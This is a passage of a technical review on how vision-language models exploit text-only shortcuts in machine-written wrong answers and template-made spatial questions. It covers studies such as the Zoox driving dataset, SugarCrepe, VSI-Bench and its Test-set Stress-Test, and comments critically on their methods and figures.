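| 25% text only | 58.6 | 62.6 |
| All with images | 57.6 | 54.8 |

Cutting the share of examples with images from 75% to 25% made almost no difference. Removing them entirely lowered scores by about 10 to 12 points, so the models needed some images, but a modest number was enough. The gain from text alone was only 3 to 4 points, and part of it may come from learning the answer format. Before tuning, the models gave the same answer, "yes" or "no", to every question on POPE and MME, so any training that taught them to answer the question could have helped.

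Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Do we Really Need Visual Instructions?*, removed visual instructions altogether. Their method, ViFT, trains a model on image captions and text-only instructions. It still uses a great many images, and other vision-language models wrote many of the captions, so the data is neither image-free nor free of synthetic text. The model never trains on a question that requires both abilities at once, so ViFT combines them when the model answers. It runs the question once with the image and once without, and adds the internal states that the two runs produce in the upper half of the language model's layers:

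h′ = α·h(v, q) + β·h(q)

Here h(v, q) is the state for question q with image v, and h(q) is the state for the question alone. For visual reasoning, Liu and colleagues set α to 1 and β to 0.1 to give the question's wording some extra weight. This raised the score on MathVista, a set of math questions about images, from 46.1 to 49.2. Increasing β to 0.4 made performance drop suddenly.

ViFT outscored LLaVA-OneVision, a strong model trained on visual instructions, on two other sets of visual mathematics problems, MathVerse (34.8 against 31.0) and MathVision (24.0 against 18.1). It also led on the part of MathVerse that depends most on the diagrams (28.6 against 26.2), which suggests that it was not relying only on the text. On MathVista, however, it was nine points behind, with the larger gap on the general questions about images. ViFT's language model may also have given it an advantage, since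 at least one rival, Qwen2-VL, used an older model from the same family.

When Liu and colleagues added a small set of simple questions about images to a model's training data, its score on MathVista rose from 49.2 to 55.4, but its score on MathVision fell from 24.0 to 20.5. They suspect that the short answers in the new data interfered with the longer reasoning the model had learned from text. This resembles the format effect that Xu and colleagues found. It means that a benchmark score can change after tuning even if the model uses the image no better or worse than before.

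A model may score better after text-only training because it reasons better about what it sees in the image, or because it has learned facts that let it answer without the image. For example, knowing how to subtract helps a model work out how much more rain a bar chart shows for May than for April, but only if it can read the bars. A model that knows about planets can name Mercury as the planet in a diagram that is closest to the Sun without looking at the diagram. Blind scores would separate the two cases, because learning about planets would raise them and learning to subtract would not.

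Han, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to See Before Seeing*, tried a procedure that encourages the second kind of answer. In "blind visual instruction tuning", a model first trains on the questions and answers of a visual instruction set without the pictures, then goes through normal tuning with the pictures. They tested it on two 7-billion-parameter models, one whose language training had used more everyday web text and literature, and one whose language training had used more code, mathematics and academic writing.

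| Type of benchmark | Change, first model | Change, second model |
|---|---|---|
| General | +1.2 | +1.3 |
| Knowledge | +2.0 | +2.2 |
| Text and charts in images | −0.7 | −1.0 |
| Spatial and other vision-centred tasks | +0.7 | +0.7 |

The gains were largest where a model could most easily infer answers from prior knowledge, and scores fell where it had to read details from the picture. Han and colleagues describe this as a shortcut, though they also think the blind stage teaches the model to follow instructions, so the later stage can teach vision. They advise against making the blind stage standard practice, because a model without an image should say that the image is missing.

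The pattern supports their interpretation, but the changes are small and all the experiments used one random seed, so some of the differences could be due to chance. The blind stage also adds training, so a comparison with an equal amount of training on unrelated text instructions is needed to show whether the questions and answers in the visual set mattered or whether practice at following instructions was enough. The result also does not show whether the models learned statistical shortcuts from the dataset's answers or became more likely to use knowledge-based shortcuts. Text-only training on spatial questions makes that distinction easier to draw.

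Other experiments by Han and colleagues suggest that language training gives models useful knowledge. They trained 3-billion-parameter language models with different amounts of code, mathematics and scientific reasoning, then connected them to three different image encoders. More reasoning text improved scores on visual reasoning benchmarks with all three encoders. They take this as evidence that language training gives a model a general ability to reason, which it can apply to images. But the result would be the same if the models could answer the questions without the image, because the choice of encoder would then hardly matter.

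Han and colleagues therefore also asked some of the models to explain their answers, and had another language model judge the explanations. As the share of code-reasoning text in training rose from 0% to 100%, the share of explanations judged logically sound rose from 4.5% to 9.5%. This is some sign of better reasoning, though over 90% of explanations still failed.

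## Training experiments with machine-written wrong answers

General instruction sets differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of machine-written text on a model. Multiple-choice questions allow a cleaner comparison, because researchers can keep the images, questions and right answers the same and change only the wrong options. If a model trained on one version relies less on the images than a model trained on the other, the wrong options are the likely cause.

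### One driving dataset, two sets of wrong answers

Kulgod, Ye and colleagues (2026) made this comparison at Zoox, a self-driving car company, in *Reducing Text Bias in Synthetically Generated MCQAs for VLMs in Autonomous Driving*. They began with 59,940 ten-second clips of traffic seen from above. Each clip has a label for what one road user is doing, such as turning, reversing or changing lanes, and the twelve manoeuvres are about equally common. An automated check then searched each clip for the road user and, if it found none, changed the label to "agent not visible". That label makes up 18.8% of the data.

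Google's Gemini 2.5 turned each label into a question and a right answer, with instructions to add nothing that the label did not contain. It then used the question, the video and the right answer to write three wrong answers that sounded plausible but did not fit the video.

Gemini therefore wrote all four options, but it produced the right one by restating a label and the others by inventing alternatives. That difference could show in the wording, as with the folded newspaper, or in other ways. For example, if Gemini seldom offered reversing as a wrong answer, reversing would usually be right when it appeared. The right answer might also resemble the other three more than they resemble each other, because Gemini wrote each of them as an alternative to it. Kulgod and colleagues do not identify the cues in their data. They had already made sure that the right answer was equally common in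 each position and had checked a sample by hand for giveaways such as length or jargon.

For a second version of the dataset, they replaced Gemini's wrong answers with right answers from other clips. For each question, they picked three other labels, took one right answer from a clip with each label, and changed only the reference to the road user. Gemini therefore wrote every option in this version as the right answer to some question.

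They trained Qwen2-VL-2B, a small open vision-language model, on each version. Training on the version with Gemini's wrong answers raised its accuracy on held-out questions from 29.2% to 93.8%. Expert labellers averaged only 88.7% on a sample of 360 of these questions, which suggests that the model was using something other than the video.

Kulgod and colleagues then tested the trained models with the video input set to zero. Because the option "agent not visible" is a sensible answer about a blank video, they divided the questions by the role of that option. The table gives the accuracy with the video zeroed.

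| "Agent not visible" is | Trained with Gemini's wrong answers | Trained with borrowed wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| the right answer | 99.7% | 100% |
| a wrong option | 64.7% | 0.2% |
| not among the options | 91.9% | 27.9% |

The last row is the easiest to interpret, because none of the options fits a blank video and guessing gives 25%. The model trained with Gemini's wrong answers still chose the correct answer 91.9% of the time, up from 23.4% on the same questions before training. This is direct evidence that training on the data taught the shortcut.

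When "agent not visible" was a wrong option, the same model usually chose the answer that would have been right with the video. It often relied on cues in the text rather than the blank input, although it had never seen a blank video in training and may not have treated one as an empty road.

Kulgod and colleagues take the 100% and 0.2% in the other column as signs that the second model relies on visual evidence, but a model that chose "agent not visible" whenever it was offered, regardless of the video, would get almost exactly these scores. Training would also have encouraged this habit. The reported percentages fit a test set in which the option was right in 309 questions and wrong in 479, or right 39% of the time, compared with 25% for an average option. Only the last row can show that borrowing the wrong answers removed most of the shortcut.

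### What a test without training misses

Before training any models, Kulgod and colleagues gave several existing ones the text of the questions without the videos. On the version with Gemini's wrong answers, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 38.1%, the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash 32.7% and Qwen2-VL-7B 29.6%. From these results alone, the dataset's text would seem to contain slight clues to the correct answers.

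An untrained model can only use cues it already recognises, whereas a statistical shortcut has to be learned from the dataset. Gemini may have done best because its own phrasing was familiar. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) reports a similar effect in legal questions without images. When Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 wrote the wrong answers, it picked the right answer from the options alone 38.1% of the time, compared with 27.4% on the human-written originals of the same 113 questions. With so few questions, the confidence intervals overlap (29.6% to 47.3%, and 20.1% to 36.3%), so the effect is uncertain. The paper nevertheless recommends against testing a model on wrong answers written by a model from its own family, since this is easy to avoid.

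Using another company's model to write the wrong answers may not prevent shortcuts. *Corpus Prevalence of Multiple-Choice Question Options* (2026) found that, for text questions, wrong answers from different language models resemble one another and mostly differ from those people write. If the resemblance extends to the cues that separate right from wrong answers, a model could learn a shortcut from one generator's data and use it on another's.

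Developers still check for text shortcuts using models that haven't been trained on the questions. *SuperMemory-VQA* (2026), a test about long first-person videos, gave a language model with 8 billion parameters only the questions and options. The model scored 23.8%, just under the 25% expected from guessing, and the paper concludes that very little information leaks through the text. The result shows that general knowledge helps little, but it doesn't rule out patterns that a model could learn from similar questions. Qwen2-VL-2B also scored below 25% on the Zoox questions before training raised its score to 91.9%. A model can learn such patterns only if it is trained on the benchmark's questions or others from the same pipeline. Brown and colleagues turned the idea of training on a benchmark's text into a general check, the Test-set Stress-Test.

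### Why the repaired questions gave lower scores

With the video present, the model trained on borrowed wrong answers scored 75.7%, 18 points below the model trained on Gemini's. Both models were trained on the same clips, and Kulgod and colleagues kept the vision encoder and connector frozen in both runs, so the higher-scoring model is unlikely to have been much better at recognising manoeuvres. It more probably used the text cues to answer questions it could not answer from the video, which would mean it relied on the shortcut even when the video was available.

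But the borrowed options may also be harder. The labels distinguish "stationary" vehicles, which are parked, from "stopped" ones, which are waiting at a light or a sign. Gemini may have avoided such close alternatives, whereas a random draw of labels sometimes includes them. Testing the model trained on Gemini's wrong answers with the video and the borrowed options could separate the two explanations, but Kulgod and colleagues report no such test.

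Two changes recovered most of the lost accuracy. One was to train the vision encoder and connector too, since ordinary pretraining includes few views from above. The other was to remove the answer options from some examples early in training, so that the model had to write the answer itself and could not rely on differences in wording between the options.

They give the fraction of examples without options at training step t as

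x(t) = max(d_min, d_max − d_min·(t/τ)²)

with d_min = 0%, d_max = 100% and τ = 670 steps. As printed, the formula gives 100% at every step, so the options would never return. The description says that they return gradually, which would fit

x(t) = d_max − (d_max − d_min)·(t/τ)²

until step 670. On that reading, training starts with no options at all, 75% of examples still lack them at step 335, and every example has them from step 670 onwards.

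| Training on borrowed wrong answers | With video | Video zeroed, "not visible" not offered |
|---|---|---|
| Vision parts frozen | 75.7% | 27.9% |
| Vision parts frozen, options dropped early | 77.3% | 30.4% |
| All parts trained | 88.1% | 29.5% |
| All parts trained, options dropped early | 92.1% | 29.9% |

Training all the parts accounts for about 12 of the 16 points gained. Dropping options added 4 more when all parts were trained, but less than 2 when the vision parts were frozen. Kulgod and colleagues write that dropping options also made the model less sensitive to removing the video, but the blind scores rose slightly in both comparisons. The table does show how a shortcut can hide a fault elsewhere in a system. With Gemini's wrong answers, the model reached 93.8% with frozen vision parts, a score that gave no sign that those parts needed training.

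A small leak probably remains. The 27.9% corresponds to about 281 right answers out of 1,008, roughly two standard errors above the 252 expected from guessing. The questions are one possible source, because Gemini knew the label when it wrote them and both versions of the dataset use the same questions.

Borrowing answers can also push a model's blind score too low. When *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* tried it on legal questions, the score fell to 16.8%, well below chance. The borrowed answers were chosen for their similarity to the question, which made the three wrong answers resemble each other and left the right one as the odd one out. Anyone who knows that a model avoids the right answer can exploit that pattern. Untrained models also scored below chance on the repaired Zoox questions, at 20% to 21%. A model could have learned to reverse such a pattern during training, but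 the blind score after training was still only 27.9%.

The study covers one small model, one task and a single random seed. Gemini's training data presumably included little overhead traffic video, and Kulgod and colleagues suggest that this may have produced some of the cues, so ordinary footage could give a smaller effect. The repair also changed both the wording of the wrong answers and how often each manoeuvre appears among them, so it is unclear which of these had made the right answer identifiable.

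Machine authorship alone is still an unlikely cause of this result, because Gemini also wrote every sentence in the repaired version, where the shortcut almost disappeared. A more likely cause is a pipeline that produces right and wrong answers by different methods. People could leave the same kind of trace if they wrote only the right answers or only the wrong ones.

### When one answer is far more common

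The Zoox labels were balanced, which rules out the simpler shortcut of favouring the most common answer. Other driving data allows that shortcut. In the supplement to *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?* (2025), Xie, Kong and colleagues counted the answers in DriveLM-nuScenes, a set of questions about street scenes. "Going ahead" dominates the answers to multiple-choice questions about what another road user is doing. By their count, "going straight" is the answer to about 79% of the questions about the car's own behaviour in both the training and validation sets.

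DriveLM-Agent, a model tuned on this data, still answered over 90% of the questions about other road users correctly when Xie and colleagues replaced all its visual features with zeros. It had memorised the majority answers, which work without any cues from wording because most cars drive straight ahead most of the time. Repeating the most common answer is also a reasonable response to a blank input, so the score is stronger evidence that the test is poor than that the model ignores images when it has them. For their own benchmark, Xie and colleagues selected 200 frames with a more even spread of answers, but kept common manoeuvres the most frequent to reflect real traffic.

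### Wrong captions that sounded wrong

Earlier experiments on image captions found much the same problem. They used CLIP and its variants, which do not write answers, so their results are not a guide to current assistants. But their designs are still useful because they tested models with the picture present.

Hard negatives test whether a model understands how words combine. A hard negative is a wrong caption that differs slightly from the true one. The model sees a photograph with both captions and has to give the true one the higher score. In the early benchmarks, programs made hard negatives by replacing a word, swapping two words or shuffling the order. This produced captions such as "The grass is eating the horse", which a reader can reject without seeing the photograph.

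Hsieh, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *SUGARCREPE*, measured how well a model could score by using such oddities, without access to the images. They had two text-only models each choose the caption it rated higher. One model rates how plausible a statement is, and the other checks grammar. On nine of ten benchmark tasks, a text-only model beat the best of 17 CLIP models.

Their repair had three stages. ChatGPT wrote new hard negatives, with instructions to keep them sensible and grammatical. People removed those that happened to be true of the picture. Finally, an algorithm discarded examples until neither text-only rating could identify the true caption. For each example it calculated two gaps,

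g₁ = M₁(true caption) − M₁(wrong caption)
g₂ = M₂(true caption) − M₂(wrong caption)

where M₁ is the plausibility rating and M₂ the grammar rating. It divided the plane of possible gaps into a grid and paired each cell with its mirror image on the other side of zero. Wherever one cell of a pair held more examples, it kept a random selection of the same size as the smaller cell. For every example in which the true caption sounds better by some margin, the final set then has another in which the wrong one sounds better by about as much. Both text-only models fell to between 49% and 50% on the resulting 7,512 examples. The procedure guarantees this only for the two ratings it used, and a text-only model trained on the captions might find other cues.

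To test what CLIP learns from hard negatives, Hsieh and colleagues also fine-tuned it on COCO captions, with and without program-generated hard negatives, and tested it on both kinds of wrong caption. The photographs and true captions in both tests came from COCO.

| Change to the caption | Wrong captions in the test | Tuned without hard negatives | Tuned with hard negatives | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
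| Word replaced | Program-made | 77.1% | 94.5% | 95.3% |
| Word replaced | SugarCrepe | 84.8% | 88.3% | 98.7% |
| Words swapped | Program-made | 68.8% | 94.5% | 100% |
| Words swapped | SugarCrepe | 70.8% | 76.2% | 99.5% |

Hard negatives removed about four fifths of the errors on the program-made captions but only about one fifth on SugarCrepe, so having less room to improve does not fully explain the smaller gains on SugarCrepe. The clearest case was captions that a program made false by adding "no" or "not". Training on these raised the score on the matching test from 61.2% to 99.5%, slightly above the human score, but rejecting every caption with one of those words would have done nearly as well.

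Hsieh and colleagues conclude that the tuned models had learned to exploit the artifacts. Because the models had the photographs throughout the test, the result is evidence that they used a shortcut when they could have used the image. For the replaced words, this conclusion follows only if ChatGPT's changes are not simply subtler. Some of the training carried over to SugarCrepe, so the models may also have learned something beyond the artifacts.

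The experiment also provides some evidence in favour of machine-written text. ChatGPT's wrong captions contained fewer giveaways than those of simple programs, even before the final filtering. ChatGPT changed a few words in a human-written caption, which leaves less room for a recognisable style than writing a whole answer does.

### Models that reject harmless rewordings

A model can also learn to recognise edited captions, even when the edit leaves no clumsy phrasing. Every edited caption in the usual training set is wrong, so the rule "edited means wrong" always works there. Kamath, Hsieh and colleagues (2024) tested for this shortcut in *The Hard Positive Truth about Vision-Language Compositionality* using hard positives, which are captions that have been changed slightly but are still true. For the caption "cutting board next to pan", "cutting board far from pan" is a hard negative and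 "cutting board near pan" is a hard positive.

Kamath and colleagues made 27,443 hard positives by replacing words and 28,748 by changing the order of phrases. Each photograph then had an original caption, a hard negative and a hard positive. In the usual test, the original caption only has to score higher than the hard negative. In the stricter test, the hard positive must also score higher than the hard negative. They also measured brittleness, the share of cases in which only one of the two true captions scores above the hard negative. The results for replaced words include DAC-LLM, a version of CLIP that other researchers had tuned on hard negatives and captions from a language model.

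| Model | Original beats hard negative | Both true captions beat it | Brittleness |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 61.6% | 46.8% | 23.2% |
| DAC-LLM | 87.6% | 48.9% | 40.1% |
| CLIP tuned on hard negatives | 73.9% | 55.7% | 21.0% |
| CLIP tuned on hard negatives and hard positives | 69.0% | 58.0% | 16.9% |
| Random scores | 50.0% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| People | 97% | 97% | 0% |

DAC-LLM scores 26 points higher than CLIP on the usual test but only 2 points higher on the strict one. On average, its match scores were slightly lower for rewordings that kept the meaning (0.131) than for false captions (0.134). The original captions averaged 0.160. Under the behavioural definition of understanding, an answer should stay the same when only the wording changes, so most of DAC-LLM's gain on the usual test does not count as better understanding.

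Tuning on hard negatives increased brittleness less uniformly than Kamath and colleagues suggest. They write that brittleness increased in almost all cases, but of the seven models they took from earlier work, two became less brittle on replaced words and two on changed order. The size of the drop from the usual test to the strict one can also mislead, since random scores alone would produce a 17-point drop. Some hard positives also use unusual phrases, such as "chestnut grass" for brown grass, which a model might score low because such phrases were rare in its training captions.

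The last comparison in the table is better controlled, because Kamath and colleagues trained both models themselves on COCO. They had the language model Llama 2 write a hard positive for each of 591,753 captions and added these to the hard negatives. This lowered the usual score by 5 points, raised the strict score by 2 and lowered brittleness by 4. Hard positives break the rule "edited means wrong", and adding them weakened the models' reliance on it, as one would expect if they had learned that rule. Training on hard positives alone pushed the model towards the opposite rule, that edits never matter, and its usual score fell to 58.5%, below that of untuned CLIP. Training on only one type of edit, swapped phrases or replaced words, did not make a model comparably robust to the other, and all the models still performed far worse than people.

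### Cheaper checks on larger datasets

Builders of caption datasets can check for text cues while they are still generating the captions. In *HNC*, Dönmez, Tilli and colleagues (2023) describe more than 16 million training captions that a program filled in from annotated scenes. After each revision of the program, they trained BERT, a text-only language model, to tell right captions from wrong ones without the pictures. The same check exposed the shortcut in the Zoox data, but here they used it to guide the dataset's construction.

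At first, the program could replace an object or attribute with any other from the same scene, which produced captions about a man eating a couch. BERT reached about 70% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. Restricting replacements to combinations that seemed possible lowered this to 66%. The program still chose evenly among the permitted words, whereas true captions use some words, such as "to the left of", far more than others. Matching those frequencies lowered BERT's accuracy to 58%, and allowing only combinations that occur in the annotations lowered it to 57%.

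Captions about numbers kept a larger leak, at about 65%, because a living room usually has one sofa and a caption that mentions four is probably false. Dönmez and colleagues consider such regularities hard to remove. Balancing the numbers would make rooms with four sofas as common in the dataset as rooms with one, which they are not in real photographs.

Training on these captions still raised the score of VisualBERT, one of their vision-language models, from 48.3% to 67.9% on a separate test with human-written captions. With the pictures blanked out, models of this kind kept an advantage of about 3 points on the counting captions, so text cues explain little of the gain. This agrees with the theoretical expectation that a modest shortcut in the data weakens a model's use of images without eliminating it.

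Some later work uses a weaker check. Gandhi, Olcay and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Sources of Compositional Failure in Vision-Language Models*, introduce COMPASS, a caption test with 274,000 pairs in one part and 87,000 in another. They acknowledge that text-only models could exploit earlier benchmarks, but call the full SugarCrepe procedure "not feasible" at this scale. GPT-4o mini proposes the replacement words, software corrects the grammar, and no person checks each result. The larger part has four wrong captions for each true one, because previous work had found that tests with a single wrong caption give unstable results and understate failures.

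Instead of using a text-only baseline, they measured perplexity, which is how surprising a text is to a language model, here the old GPT-2. They matched each true caption with the wrong caption closest to it in perplexity, then compared the two groups using a rank correlation r, which is zero when the groups overlap completely. For changed objects and attributes, r was below 0.1, which they call negligible. For changed relations it was about 0.26, which they call small. An r of 0.26 means that if one caption is drawn at random from each group, the caption from one particular group will have the higher perplexity 63% of the time.

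This check could miss a strong shortcut because it compares the two groups as wholes, while a model taking the test compares captions of the same picture. Suppose true captions range in perplexity from 20 to 200, and every edit raises it by 2%. The groups would overlap almost completely and r would be close to zero, yet choosing the caption with lower perplexity would always be right. SugarCrepe's method avoids this problem by using the gap within each pair. Running a text-only model on the finished test would also have detected such a shortcut, and would have taken little work.

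The omission affects one of the main findings. Gandhi and colleagues compared long captions with the same content divided into short ones, each about a single object, attribute or relation. CE-CLIP, a model tuned on hard negatives, did better on the long captions than on the short ones, and they infer that such training can improve joint reasoning. For captions with twelve objects and attributes, CE-CLIP ranked the true caption above all twelve wrong ones 26.6% of the time. An ordinary CLIP model did so 7.5% of the time, about what random ranking would give. But on the short captions, CE-CLIP got all twelve right 6.2% of the time, less than the ordinary model's 9.6%.

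CE-CLIP was worse at verifying the parts of a caption but much better at picking out the whole caption. The longer caption may give it useful context, as Gandhi and colleagues believe. But a model that had learned to notice edits could show the same pattern, since a longer caption provides more context in which a replaced word looks out of place. Gandhi and colleagues cite the results on hard positives, but COMPASS contains no hard positives. Adding versions of the long captions that are reworded without changing their meaning would help to decide between the two explanations.

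## Training experiments with template-made spatial questions

The answer to a numerical question can be easy to predict, even with no wrong options to give it away. This is often true of spatial questions about video that are made from templates. Developers also tend to generate the training and test questions with the same program, so a model can learn the usual answers in training and reuse them on the test.

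### One program for training and testing

VSI-Bench has 5,130 questions about videos of indoor scenes. About half require a number, such as the distance between two objects or the size of a room, and answers close to the true value earn partial credit. The rest are multiple-choice.

Brown and colleagues found regularities in both kinds. Many counting answers are "2", room sizes cluster around a typical value, and in questions about the order in which objects appear, certain objects tend to appear in certain positions. Many kinds of object also vary little in size. Dishwashers average 90.4 cm with a standard deviation of 3.4 cm, so a model that always answers "90" will usually be off by less than 4%. A fixed answer doesn't work for radiators, which average 146.3 cm with a standard deviation of 110.4 cm.

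Shortcuts based on typical sizes are hard to classify as either statistical or knowledge-based. Unlike the frequency of "2", which is a fact about the dataset, the height of a dishwasher is about 90 cm in most kitchens, so a model that learns this in training gains true knowledge that will help it elsewhere.

*Cambrian-S* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) lists a baseline for this test that always gives the most common answer to each type of question. It scores 34.0 on average and 62.1 on counting. GPT-4o, which had the videos, also averaged 34.0.

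Brown and colleagues used the VSI-Bench program to generate questions about other scenes, taken from the training splits of three indoor-scan datasets, and sampled 10,000 of them to make VSI-Train-10k. To see what training adds, they fine-tuned LLaVA-Video-7B on this set. Its VSI-Bench score rose by 20.4 points with the video, to 57.1, and by 18.8 points without it, to 44.7. The vision-blind gap grew by only 1.6 points, to 12.4.

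The meaning of the blind score depends on how the model was trained. If it was trained on text alone, the 18.8 points would show only that the text contains patterns a model can learn. Brown and colleagues do not say whether the model received the videos during tuning, but it presumably did, because they report both scores for a single tuned model and mention no separate text-only run. If so, the model learned the text patterns even though it could have used the videos, which supports the second claim against synthetic data, that training teaches the shortcuts.

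The model may have learned visual skills even though the two gains are almost equal. For example, it might answer "2" without the video and count the chairs with it, and such a question would add to both gains. Some of the blind gain is also fairly harmless. The untuned model scored 25.9 blind, below the 34.0 of the fixed answers (though the two averages weight the questions differently), so part of what the model learned was a sensible range for each type of answer.

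### Training on the test set to find its patterns

The Test-set Stress-Test by Brown and colleagues measures how much a text-only model could learn from the test itself:

1. Divide the test questions at random into five parts.
2. Tune a language model, Qwen2-7B, on the questions, answer options and right answers from four of the parts. The tuning method is LoRA, which trains a small number of added weights.
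3. Test the model on the fifth part. The score for a multiple-choice question is the probability it gives to the right option, and the score for a numerical question depends on how close its answer is.
4. Repeat until the model has been tested on every part, starting each time from the untuned model.

Every question x then has a score s(x) from a model that never trained on it. If s₀(x) is the same model's score before tuning and N is the number of questions, the result for the whole benchmark is

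Δ = (1/N) Σ [s(x) − s₀(x)]

Subtracting s₀(x) removes what the model already knew and leaves what it learned from the test's text. The procedure took about 36 minutes for VSI-Bench on one graphics processor. Brown and colleagues calculated the changes below from unrounded scores.

| Benchmark | Before tuning | After tuning | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench | 24.7 | 42.7 | +17.9 |
| CV-Bench | 47.3 | 60.3 | +13.1 |
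| MMStar (questions chosen to need the image) | 24.2 | 29.5 | +5.4 |
| VideoMME (general questions about video) | 29.2 | 33.4 | +4.1 |
| MMMU, multiple-choice | 34.2 | 33.6 | −0.7 |

Before tuning, Qwen2-7B scored 24.2% on MMStar and 25.5% on the multiple-choice part of VSI-Bench, both close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Both benchmarks would therefore have passed a blind test that didn't include tuning. After tuning, the model's score rose by 5.4 points on MMStar and by 13.6 points on the VSI-Bench questions.

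The result for MMMU depends on the scoring. The average probability of the right option fell by 0.7 points, but the share of questions on which the model gave the right option the highest probability rose by 5.4 points. This can happen when a model becomes less confident. For example, if the probabilities of the right options on two questions change from 0.9 and 0.2 before tuning to 0.5 and 0.5 afterwards, the average falls from 0.55 to 0.50, but the number of right answers can rise from one to two. MMMU may therefore have some learnable patterns, though GPT-4o's ability to answer about half of these questions without the images must come mostly from knowledge it already had.

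The CV-Bench figure is also uncertain. Before tuning, the model often began its answer with a word instead of an option letter, and Brown and colleagues scored those answers as random guesses. Counting them as wrong would raise the gain to 18.4 points, but part of that gain would come from learning the answer format. The gain also varied from about 13 to 18 points when they repeated the test.

Most of the patterns the model learned from VSI-Bench hold across scenes. Questions about the same scene can fall into different parts, so the model could have learned about particular rooms, but when Brown and colleagues kept all the questions about a scene together, the gain fell only slightly, to 17.0. The tuned LLaVA-Video-7B, whose language model is also Qwen2, had a blind score of 44.7 after training on questions about other scenes, close to the 42.7 that Qwen2-7B reached after training on the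 test itself. The scoring differs a little, but the similarity suggests that the shortcuts come from how the program turns indoor scenes into questions, and that any training set made the same way would contain them.

### Removing the predictable questions

Brown and colleagues also released a reduced test, VSI-Bench-Debiased. They hand-wrote filters for each question type, using only statistics about the answers. For example, one filter is based on how close an object's size is to the average for its kind, and others are based on how often an option or a pair of objects is the answer. The filters removed 2,768 questions, or 54% of the test. This left 2,362. The filters removed 85.7% of the medium-difficulty questions about relative direction but only 2.3% of the easy ones, so scores on the two versions are not directly comparable.

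The table shows how LLaVA-Video-7B did on each version before and after training on the 10,000 template questions.

| | Original, with video | Original, without | Debiased, with video | Debiased, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 36.7 | 25.9 | 31.3 | 20.3 |
| After tuning | 57.1 | 44.7 | 48.7 | 32.0 |
| Gain | +20.4 | +18.8 | +17.4 | +11.7 |

The tuned model scores 16.7 points higher with the video than without it on the debiased set, compared with 12.4 points on the original. Removing the same number of questions at random left the gap at 12.4 on average, so the filters made the test better at separating answers that use the video from answers that don't. The model was unchanged and had still learned enough from the text to gain 11.7 points on the debiased set without the video.

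Some of those points may come from patterns that the filters missed, and the filters may also have created new patterns. If the filters remove dishwashers of ordinary size, for instance, the remaining ones will be unusually large or small, and a model trained on such questions could learn to avoid the ordinary answer. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that pruning can create new patterns and that they did not repeat the stress test on the reduced set.

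They also tried an automatic method, Iterative Bias Pruning. It removes a batch of the questions with the highest s(x), then rescores the rest, because removing some questions changes how predictable the others are. It repeats this until it has removed a set number of questions or no score exceeds a threshold. On VSI-Bench the scores came from a random forest, a simple statistical model that used features such as the average size of each kind of object. That feature accounted for nearly all of its predictions about object size, on which the model scored 61.4, compared with 29.9 for the fixed answer.

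When the method was applied within each question type, it removed 54% of the questions, and the tuned model's gap widened to between 14.1 and 14.7 points. The gap widened more than with random removal but less than with the hand-written filters. A version that did not separate the question types removed 19.5% of the questions and left the gap unchanged.

How predictable a question is also depends a great deal on which model scores it. Of the 200 questions that the language model ranked highest for removal, only 68 were among the 1,000 that the random forest ranked highest, compared with about 39 expected by chance. The two models used slightly different rankings, so the comparison is not exact.

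### Training on the questions without the images

Training on text alone gives another estimate of how much a model can improve without visual input. In *Scaling Spatial Intelligence with Multimodal Foundation Models*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) introduced SenseNova-SI, a group of models trained on about 8 million examples, most of them spatial questions. Their data includes VSI-590K, a training set modelled on VSI-Bench. They trained InternVL3-8B, an open vision-language model, on 800,000 examples, once with the images and once with all visual input removed. The last column shows the gain from text-only training divided by the gain from training with images.

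| Benchmark | Untuned | Trained with images | Trained on text only | Text-only share of gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench | 42.1 | 60.9 | 50.2 | 43% |
| VSI-Bench-Debiased | 38.5 | 53.8 | 42.4 | 25% |
| MindCube-Tiny | 41.5 | 56.9 | 44.2 | 18% |
| MMSI-Bench | 28.0 | 36.4 | 28.2 | 2% |

On VSI-Bench, text-only training produced 8.1 of the 18.8 points gained, and on the debiased set 3.9 of 15.3. On MMSI-Bench it produced only 0.2 of 8.4. Experts wrote the MMSI-Bench questions by hand, so the usual answers to a template are of little help there. Cai and colleagues conclude that visual input is critical, and the MMSI-Bench result supports them well. (They tested two further benchmarks, but give different untuned scores for those elsewhere in the paper, so the shares would be unreliable.)

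Text shortcuts could account for less than 43% of the sighted model's gain. The blind model may have learned to answer "2" while the sighted model learned to count, and both would then improve on the same questions. The other 57% may not all come from understanding, because a model trained with images can learn shortcuts within them, such as guessing the size of a room from the kind of furniture in it.

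The share also depends on the baseline. Cai and colleagues compare the text-only run with the untuned model's score with images, and do not specify whether they gave the text-only model images when they tested it. By the same calculation, LLaVA-Video-7B could make 39% of its 20.4-point gain without the video, because its blind score after tuning, 44.7, was only 8.0 points above its untuned score with the video. Comparing its blind scores before and after tuning gives 92%.

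MindCube gives a clearer example of two models that could use a similar shortcut but behaved differently. It tests whether a model can work out a scene's layout from a few pictures, and guessing scores 33%. A 3-billion-parameter model tuned on MindCube's own training questions scored 51.7% with the pictures and 50.7% without them. The full SenseNova-SI model, whose training also included MindCube questions, scored 85.6% with the pictures and 52.5% without them.

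Both models could therefore answer about half the questions correctly from the text alone. Adding the pictures raised the smaller model's score by one point and SenseNova-SI's by 33. Cai and colleagues also rotated the answer options and gave credit only when a model was right in every rotation. The smaller model fell to 23.1%, while SenseNova-SI still scored 75.6%. The models differ in size and amount of training data, so it is unclear which difference mattered. But SenseNova-SI's results show that a model can learn a strong text shortcut and still learn to use the images.

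### Gains that persist on the debiased set

Developers of spatial training data often address concerns about shortcuts by testing on VSI-Bench-Debiased. Brown, Ray and colleagues (2025) did this in *SIMS-V*, which has the same lead author as the stress test. They generated houses in a simulator, filmed tours through them, and used the simulator's records to write questions and answers. After training on 25,000 of these, LLaVA-Video-7B gained 8.4 points on VSI-Bench and 7.7 on the debiased set, both of which use real videos. LLaVA-OneVision-7B gained 5.4 points on each. Brown, Ray and colleagues take the gains on the debiased set as confirmation that the models learned genuine visual reasoning.

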